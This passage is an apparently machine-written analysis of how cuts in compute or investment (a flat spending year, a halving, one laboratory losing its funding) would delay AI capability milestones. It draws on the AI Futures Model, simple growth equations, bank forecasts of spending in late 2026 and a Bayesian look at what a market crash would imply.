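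The date is less certain than it seems from the argument. Financial analysts expect the largest companies' spending to level off after 2027, and OpenAI projected in 2025 that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Long lead times, by contrast, would slow expansion but make it last longer. Epoch AI describes ways to shorten the waits: companies can apply for permits before they have the money, governments can intervene, and investors could use better benchmarks to judge what a model is worth before anyone deploys it. Any of these would spread the fast period over more years.

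Rising revenue could also allow spending to keep growing. If AI companies earned as much as OpenAI plans to, and then kept multiplying their sales, they would take a larger share of a growing economy, and the 5 per cent ceiling would be too low. This reply only works if AI becomes very valuable before it is as advanced as the original argument requires, so it is strongest if capabilities are already improving quickly.

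The strength of the argument depends most on whether better methods need growing compute. If methods kept improving threefold a year after 2030 regardless of spending, the horizon would double about every 11 months instead of every 27, and the next seven doublings would take six and a half years instead of more than 15. Self-sustaining AI research would further weaken the link to spending, and under the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, 2027 would then matter more than 2030.

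## Calculating the delay when compute is cut suddenly

A laboratory that suddenly loses most of its chips keeps the models it has already trained, but its further progress slows at once. A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model compares a leading company whose R&D compute falls tenfold and stays there with the same company at constant compute. It estimates that, after the cut, getting from one level of capability to another takes about six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. A step that would have taken one year at constant compute therefore takes about six, a delay of about five years.

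Losing nine tenths of its compute is a much deeper cut than a laboratory would suffer from a fall in purchases alone. Halving a year's purchases leaves the stock of chips only about 30 per cent below the level it would otherwise have reached, so a laboratory would lose nine tenths only if it gave up chips it already uses.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading company as AI takes over its coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments, and finally all of its software research. Better coding helps less as automation proceeds, because experiments still have to wait for chips. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's settings are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The interval of 3.5 to 8 comes from running the simulation many times with different settings, so it reflects the group's uncertainty about those guesses.

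### Compute already spent

Models of AI progress usually multiply all the training compute accumulated so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. The standard version of the AI Futures Model does this, as do two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. This formula represents a sudden cut poorly, because a cut reduces the compute a laboratory can use from now on, and the formula includes only the accumulated total.

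Suppose a laboratory has used 100 units of training compute so far, all at an efficiency of 1. Its budget then falls from 100 units a year to 10. Right after the cut, its researchers find a method that doubles efficiency. The table compares three ways of calculating the laboratory's effective compute.

| Treatment of the cut | Just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the accumulated total by ten | 10 | (10 + 10) × 2 = 40 |
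| Keep the total and apply the new efficiency to all of it | 100 | (100 + 10) × 2 = 220 |
| Keep the total and apply the new efficiency only to new compute | 100 | 100 + (10 × 2) = 120 |

Dividing the total by ten overstates the loss, because it assumes the laboratory must retrain its models from scratch on the smaller budget. Keeping the total and multiplying all of it by the new efficiency understates the loss, because the new method cannot improve training runs that finished before it existed. Under this second calculation, even a tenfold cut would slow progress by only about half or less, since capability would keep rising almost as fast as methods improved. The tenfold-cut analysis modifies the AI Futures Model to use the calculation in the bottom row.

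### Deriving the slowdown

Let M be a laboratory's accumulated effective compute, T the training compute it uses each year, and A its algorithmic efficiency. Then

dM/dt = A × T.

The pace of progress is the proportional growth rate of M:

pace = A × T / M.

If T falls tenfold, the pace also falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers. The pace rises as long as A grows faster than M, and it settles when the two grow at the same rate.

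Methods improve according to the idea-production equation, here with all the inputs to research combined into a single quantity, research effort:

growth rate of A = research effort / A^β.

As before, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose compute falls by a factor of k and research effort by a factor of r. Normally r is smaller than k, because the laboratory still has its researchers.

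Now compare the full and the reduced laboratory at the moment each reaches the same capability M. Write A′ for the reduced laboratory's efficiency at that point, and N for the number of times slower it progresses. It has 1/k of the training compute, so its pace is 1/N of the full laboratory's if

A′ / A = k / N.

Its methods must also improve N times more slowly, because in both laboratories A and M have settled to the same growth rate. The idea-production equation gives

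N = r × (A′ / A)^β.

Substituting k/N for A′/A gives N^(1+β) = r × k^β, and therefore

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β)).

With k = 10, r = 4 and β = 1, N is √40, or about 6.3, slightly above the analysis's median. With less compute, the laboratory needs methods about 1.6 times as efficient (10/6.3) to reach the same capability, and it finds them more slowly. If halving compute reduced research effort in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, progress would take about 1.7 times as long.

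| β | Slowdown if research effort falls 2.5-fold | Slowdown if research effort falls 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 |

When β is close to 0, new ideas barely get harder to find, so the laboratory can make up for lost training compute with better methods, and only the loss of research effort slows it down. When β is very large, further improvements in methods are almost impossible to find, so the laboratory has to rely on training, which now proceeds at a tenth of its old rate. These two limits match those in the analysis.

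In its simulations, with the main settings at their median values, the slowdown stays between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the capability level at the time of the cut. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are improving today. If they improve tenfold a year rather than threefold for the same growth in research effort, β is about half as large. The slowdown in the example then falls from 6.3 to 5.4, so even a large difference in the pace of algorithmic progress changes the result by less than a fifth.

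### The period just after the cut

Progress is slowest immediately after the cut, before methods have improved enough to make up for some of the lost training compute. The next table shows how long a laboratory takes to multiply its effective compute. The figures are for a case where methods are improving tenfold a year when compute stops growing, r = 4 and β = 1, and AI's help with research does not grow.

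| Increase in effective compute | Months with full compute | Months with a tenth | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.8 | 30 | 7.9 |
| 10-fold | 17.5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 100-fold | 68 | 443 | 6.5 |

A milestone that was only a few months away is therefore delayed proportionally more than the formula implies. The waits in the bottom row are very long even with full compute, because neither staff nor chips are growing and ideas keep getting harder to find. Growing help from AI would shorten these waits in both columns.

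### Which way the assumptions err

The calculation assumes that a laboratory cuts compute for training, experiments and research agents in equal proportion. A real laboratory could do better by protecting whichever use of compute had become most valuable, so this assumption overstates the slowdown. The AI Futures Project also notes that a laboratory with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Its model leaves out this shift, which would reduce the slowdown further.

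Treating all training as one continuous run has the opposite effect. Laboratories sometimes have to start again, for example to adopt a new model design, and must then rebuild their effective compute from zero. A laboratory that restarted with a tenth of the training compute would need methods ten times as efficient to match its existing model. But some new methods greatly improve an existing model. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. A laboratory short of chips could look for more gains of this kind. In the example with 100 units, applying a better method to old compute as well as new gives 220 instead of 120, which suggests how much these gains might matter.

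The slowdown looks smaller when measured against frozen compute than against the recent trend of growing compute. Suppose a step would take eight months if compute kept growing, 12 months if it were frozen, and 72 months if it were cut to a tenth. After the cut, the step takes six times as long as it would with frozen compute, but nine times as long as it would on the trend.

The effect on research effort is the least certain part of the calculation, because it relies partly on researchers' own estimates. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe an earlier informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median estimate was that with a tenth of their compute, they would progress at 0.6 times their current speed, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for researchers at leading companies, whose work probably needs more compute, which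 means research effort would fall by a factor of 2.5.

With β at 1, the poll answers give a slowdown factor between 3.2 and 7.1. The factor stays above 1 even for a researcher who would work just as fast with a tenth of the chips, because the laboratory would still have lost nine tenths of its training compute. The estimate is therefore less sensitive to the poll than the spread of answers suggests, but six people working on safety are still weak evidence about research at the frontier.

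The poll also suggests that losing compute slows research more than gaining it speeds research up. The same group expected ten times as much compute to make them 1.18 times as fast, and a tenth as much to make them about 1.7 times slower. In the AI Futures Model, ten times the experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. If the researchers are right about the asymmetry, a tenfold cut would lower effort by more than 2.5-fold, and a calculation that assumed symmetric effects would understate the slowdown.

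The loss also grows as agents take over research, because a cut then removes researchers as well as experiments. When the simulated cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, and people still do more of the work, the median slowdown is about five instead of six.

### Comparison with the proportional-growth model

Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown in compute growth, not a sudden cut. Their central formula gives the pace that progress eventually reaches. If compute never grows again, that pace is zero whether the laboratory has all its chips or a tenth of them, so the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. The sixfold figure applies to the earlier years, when methods are still improving.

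The delay depends as much on what happens to compute after the cut as on the size of the cut. If compute falls tenfold but then grows 4.5-fold a year as before, the delay eventually settles at about 18 months. If compute would have stayed constant without the cut and instead stays at a tenth of that level, the delay keeps growing by about five years for every year of progress that would have happened without the cut.

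The two approaches do differ in what they treat as inputs to research. In the main version of the proportional-growth model, experimental compute is the only input to discovery, and λ measures how strongly discovery responds to it. If λ is 1, a tenfold cut in compute lowers research effort tenfold, and the formula for N gives a tenfold slowdown whatever the value of β. The AI Futures Model also counts human and AI labour, so the same cut lowers research effort by less.

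Evidence about growth rates cannot settle this disagreement. The ratio λ/β is the same whether both parameters are 1 or both are 0.5, so the proportional-growth model predicts the same long-run effect from slower growth in compute. But a sudden tenfold cut followed by a freeze makes progress 10 times slower if both are 1 and only 4.6 times slower if both are 0.5. Estimating the damage from a sudden cut therefore requires measuring λ itself.

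They also differ over self-sustaining AI research, which Whitfill and colleagues rule out and the AI Futures Model allows. This difference affects the delay in years more than it affects N. Two laboratories with equally capable models get equally skilled help from them, so that skill largely cancels out of the comparison, although the laboratory whose compute was cut can run fewer copies. But if AI research shortened a step from one year to three months, a sixfold slowdown would delay that step by 15 months instead of five years.

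### Other simulated cuts

Merely stopping the growth of compute can also cause a long delay if it happens early enough. With settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Model projected that AI would fully automate coding in 2030 and reach superintelligence 16 months later. When compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, the model projected automated coding in 2039 and superintelligence well over five years after that.

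When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, automated coding arrived in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the freeze rather than 1.2. Getting from there to superintelligence took another four years. The later freeze causes a shorter delay because automated coding is already close, so the laboratory misses out on fewer new chips before reaching it.

These simulations compare a freeze with growing compute, so their slowdowns can't be compared directly with the sixfold figure, which assumes a freeze in both cases. If automated coding is now a year or two away, a freeze today would resemble the later case more than the earlier one.

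A simulation of military strikes on data centres uses the AI Futures Model's account of software progress to study a harsher case. The strikes remove 90 per cent of the leading laboratory's present and future compute, and the attackers also damage the supply chain for AI chips. This delays superintelligence by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China, or by six months if the strikes come shortly before the system would have finished training. The 7.5-year delay is five times the 18 months that a tenfold cut causes when compute regrows 4.5-fold a year, probably in large part because damage to the supply chain also slows the regrowth.

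Estimates for smaller cuts are rougher. One estimate is that a fivefold cut, with the same human researchers, would make methods improve about half as fast. If agents did all the research, methods would improve about 3.5 times more slowly, because the laboratory could also run fewer agents. Adding the loss of training compute through the formula, with β at 1, makes total progress about 3.2 times slower with human researchers and 4.2 times slower with agents.

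The same reasoning applied to a tenfold cut gives total slowdowns of 5.6 times with human researchers and 7.5 times with agents, both inside the interval of 3.5 to 8. This is limited confirmation, because the person who made the estimate checked it against the poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland used. Nobody in the poll answered a question about a 30-fold cut, but Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from it and judged that software would then improve at about 22 per cent of its current pace. With β at 1, that implies a total slowdown of almost twelvefold.

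## Applying the methods to plausible funding shortfalls

Most banks that forecast AI spending expect it to keep rising in 2027, then grow much more slowly or not at all in 2028. A few analysts expect it to fall. The plausible shortfalls therefore range from a pause in growth to a deep cut lasting several years.

### Warnings and plans in late 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, these companies are borrowing more than the British government.

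Lenders had already become more cautious. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Investors also demanded yields above 15 per cent on a bond from CoreWeave, one of the newer companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips.

The largest companies still plan to spend more. Fitzgerald thinks that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 per cent more than in 2026. Most of the forecasts below come from *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of bank research. The UBS figures come from *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read), and the figures from the research firm Capital Economics come from *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow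 next year* (Ma, 2026).

| Forecaster | Spending in 2027 | Spending in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly growth slows sharply, perhaps to zero, by early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | |
| UBS | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| Entext | Up about 25% | |
| Morgan Stanley | | Up 12% |
| Capital Economics | Grows more slowly than in 2026 | Down about 10% |

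The forecasters do not all count the same companies, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar totals.

TS Lombard, another research firm, describes a harsher scenario. *AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, reports that the firm thinks the boom will very probably end in early 2028, with technology shares falling 40 per cent and lower AI spending reducing American output by about 2 per cent. Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6 per cent of American GDP, so a loss of that size is consistent with AI spending falling by roughly half.

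Such a fall has precedents. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* describes how telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable around 2000 because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was doubling. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90 per cent of their value. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. By Parekh's figures, investment in the internet and telecoms had peaked at 1.1 per cent of American GDP and investment in railways at 2.2 per cent, so the AI boom is larger than either.

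### Three cases

The planned path used here already includes the slowdown that most analysts expect. Spending rises by 40 per cent in 2027 and then stays constant, while chips give 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Frontier laboratories use a constant share of the world's chips. Three shortfalls can be compared with this path:

- In the flat year, spending in 2027 stays at its 2026 level and returns to the plan in 2028.
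- In the halving, spending in 2027 and 2028 is half its 2026 level. It then either returns to the plan in 2029 or grows by 40 per cent a year until it reaches the plan in 2032.
- In the collapse, one large laboratory loses all outside funding at the start of 2027 while its rivals keep to their plans.

If the chips bought in 2026 count as 100 units of compute, the working stock at the end of that year is about 167 units. The planned purchases for 2027 are 100 × 1.4 × 1.3 = 182 units. Keeping spending at its 2026 level reduces them to 130 units, and halving it from that level reduces them to 65.

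| Working stock at the end of | Planned | Flat year | Halving, quick recovery | Halving, slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 349 | 297 (15% below plan) | 232 (34% below) | 232 (34% below) |
| 2028 | 585 | 533 (9%) | 316 (46%) | 316 (46%) |
| 2030 | 1,293 | 1,241 (4%) | 1,024 (21%) | 750 (42%) |

The figures assume that all chips stay in use. If every chip stopped working after three years, the halving would leave the stock 52 per cent below plan at the end of 2028 instead of 46.

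Suppose one milestone arrives at the end of 2027 on the planned path and another at the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is between those two dates.

The low estimates of delay assume that methods improve tenfold a year whatever happens to research compute. After the halving, the stock of chips at the end of 2027 is ln(349/232) ≈ 0.41 below plan on a logarithmic scale. During 2028, chips add ln(316/232) ≈ 0.31 to effective compute and better methods add ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The near milestone is therefore late by

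0.41 / (0.31 + 2.30) ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months.

In the high estimates, improvement in methods depends entirely on experiments, as in the idea-production equation with λ and β both equal to 1. Methods initially improve threefold a year, and this rate falls gradually when compute falls short. On the planned path, effective compute grows 5.5-fold in 2027. After the halving, it grows 3.2-fold that year and reaches 5.5 times its starting level about seven months later than planned.

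| Case | Delay to the near milestone | Delay to the distant milestone | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat year | 1–2 months | 0–2 months | Whether laboratories can take chips from other users |
| Halving, quick recovery | 2–7 months | 1–8 months | How much methods depend on research compute |
| Halving, slow recovery | 2–7 months | 2–13 months | How much methods depend on research compute |
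| Collapse: first arrival at any laboratory | 0–5 months | 0–7 months | The failed laboratory's lead over its rivals |
| Collapse: arrival at the failed laboratory | 10–33 months | 17–48 months | How fast its rivals' methods improve |

Laboratories could avoid the delay from a flat year by raising their share of the world's chips from, say, 20 to 24 per cent. After the halving, they would need 37 per cent by the end of 2028 to keep to their plans, which would be much harder.

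If spending halves and recovers slowly, the high estimate of the delay to the distant milestone is 13 months. If methods kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the delay would be only four months, or about two if they improved tenfold a year. The speed of the recovery matters less, since a quick recovery reduces the high estimate to eight months. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, which would put the delay between the low and high estimates.

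Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any path of spending or compute into a forecast of time horizons. The tool is convenient for trying other cases, but it relies on their assumption that better methods come only from more compute, so the delays it forecasts will usually be closer to the high estimates.

### One laboratory loses its funding

A laboratory that depends on investors could lose most of its research compute at once. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, 70 for R&D and 30 for customers, and without investors it can pay for only 37 to 50 units. If it keeps all 30 units for customers, R&D compute falls from 70 units to between 7 and 20, a 3.5-fold to tenfold cut.

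OpenAI is more exposed to such a loss than Anthropic. It expected to spend about $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, nearly as much as the roughly $50 billion it planned to spend on compute. Anthropic's sales more than covered its computing costs in the first half of the year. But both companies' sales also depend partly on investors' money. 董 reports a TS Lombard finding that about 80 per cent of the two companies' revenue comes from 1 per cent of their customers, most of them loss-making AI start-ups that rely on venture capital. Investors who stopped funding the laboratories might stop funding those customers too.

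The formula for a sudden cut, with β at 1, implies that a step which would take the laboratory a year at constant compute would take 2.4 to 6.3 years if it relied only on its own discoveries. It would progress faster by copying its rivals. The table shows the delays if it can use all their methods and its compute stays at the reduced level. The delays are shortest with a 3.5-fold cut and methods improving tenfold a year, and longest with a tenfold cut and methods improving threefold a year. The delay is longer for the distant milestone because the rivals' compute keeps growing while the laboratory's does not.

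The date when the first laboratory reaches a capability would slip by much less. If the failed laboratory had been three months ahead, its rivals would reach each milestone three months later than it would have. If it had also done a quarter of the research that the leading laboratories share, and nobody took over its chips, everyone's methods would improve more slowly. That would delay the near milestone by at most another two months and the distant one by at most another four.

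If an AI laboratory failed, its rivals would probably rent its chips and hire its researchers. Transformer suggests that companies able to survive a crash could buy compute for a fraction of its cost and perhaps speed up their work. If the failed laboratory had been behind its rivals, its collapse might not delay progress at the frontier at all.

### Common errors

A fall in share prices does not necessarily mean a fall in investment. Todd made this point to a reader who had argued that the end of an AI bubble would slow AI far more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot, but argued that the biggest companies could keep buying chips after a crash because they have steady revenue from other businesses. Todd added that this had seemed more plausible when those companies spent less of their revenue on chips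 and relied less on debt.

Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, expects AI investment to rise in 2027 even though she expects American shares to end that year 17 per cent below their October 2026 peak. A fall in new AI debt was similarly misleading in the third quarter of 2026, when capital spending set a record.

When investment falls, compute falls later. Todd argued that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, further advances might have attracted new money. This persuaded the reader that lower investment and weaker capabilities were less likely to keep reinforcing each other.

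JPMorgan's research partly supports Todd, because much of the money that companies raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. The cases above start when purchases fall, which may be long after a company stops placing orders. If deliveries held up for two years after investors withdrew, the near milestone would not be delayed. But some contracts let companies leave early, and according to Parekh, Anthropic can leave a $45 billion agreement with the cloud company Nscale if a project in West Virginia runs late.

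It is also a mistake to assume that compute falls by the same percentage as spending. During the halving, spending in 2027 is 64 per cent below plan, but the stock of chips is only 34 per cent below plan at the end of the year. Falling chip prices would narrow the gap further.

Forecasters can also count the same delay twice, once as slow construction and once as a funding shortfall. Epoch AI expects growth in compute to slow because large projects take longer to build, even with willing investors. Parekh reports that at least 47 large data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35 per cent of the planned American capacity credible. Cancelling a project delays progress only if the company could otherwise have built it in time. The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had withdrawn from an Nscale data centre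 in Essex that was not expected to get grid power until the 2030s. If that estimate was right, the withdrawal delays no capability that was due before then.

The choice of baseline can cause the same error. A flat year leaves the stock of chips 29 per cent below the old trend but only 15 per cent below the planned path. A forecaster whose dates already allow for the expected slowdown should use the smaller figure.

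Ignoring recovery changes the estimates most for distant milestones. If spending stayed permanently at half its 2026 level, the high estimate for the distant milestone would be 27 months, about twice the estimate with a slow recovery. Redwood thinks investment could remain fairly high even after it falls, because companies would still need to replace old equipment and would not want to stop competing. But lead times make an immediate return to the plan unlikely after two years of deep cuts, so a slow recovery is the more realistic assumption if spending is halved.

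### A crash as evidence

A crash could also change what forecasters believe about AI. In a forum discussion of whether a bursting bubble should change views on near-term advanced AI, one participant distinguished between finance as an input to progress and finance as an indicator of it. Less money slows development directly, but a loss of confidence may also reveal that the technology was progressing more slowly than people thought.

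The person who began that discussion, in October 2025, considered the second effect important. In their view, investors were paying for productivity gains that had not appeared and might never appear, because language models have fundamental weaknesses and larger models bring diminishing benefits. If those weaknesses caused a crash, forecasts should lengthen even if governments or rich companies replaced the lost money.

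The other participant replied that markets can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities, such as export controls on rare earths, trouble in Taiwan's chip industry or one struggling company giving up. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) adds that companies' spending plans might exceed what they can finance, or that investors might expect less favourable policies. The same participant would trust direct evidence about models more than the market, and noted that someone who would lengthen a forecast after a crash should also have shortened it during the boom.

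Disappointing revenue is also ambiguous evidence. Redwood calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. Revenue could fall well short of that even if models improved quickly, for example because competition kept prices low. TS Lombard considers this a real risk because Chinese open-weight models are rapidly gaining customers.

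The effect on a forecast can be estimated with Bayes' rule, which says how much to change a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that AI is progressing fast and a milestone is four years away, and a 30 per cent chance that it is progressing slowly and the milestone is ten years away. The average wait is 5.8 years. Suppose also that a crash has a 20 per cent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 50 per cent chance if it is slow. After a crash, the probability of slow progress is

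(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 52 per cent,

and the average wait rises to 7.1 years. The evidence alone has lengthened the forecast by 16 months, more than the loss of money does in any version of the halving with a recovery. If the crash were equally likely in both cases, for example because a rise in interest rates caused it, the evidence would change nothing and only the delay from lost funding would remain.

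The forecaster should add the two effects when both apply, but should not count the same evidence twice. If poor test results caused the crash and the forecaster had already lengthened the forecast because of them, the crash would add little further evidence about AI.
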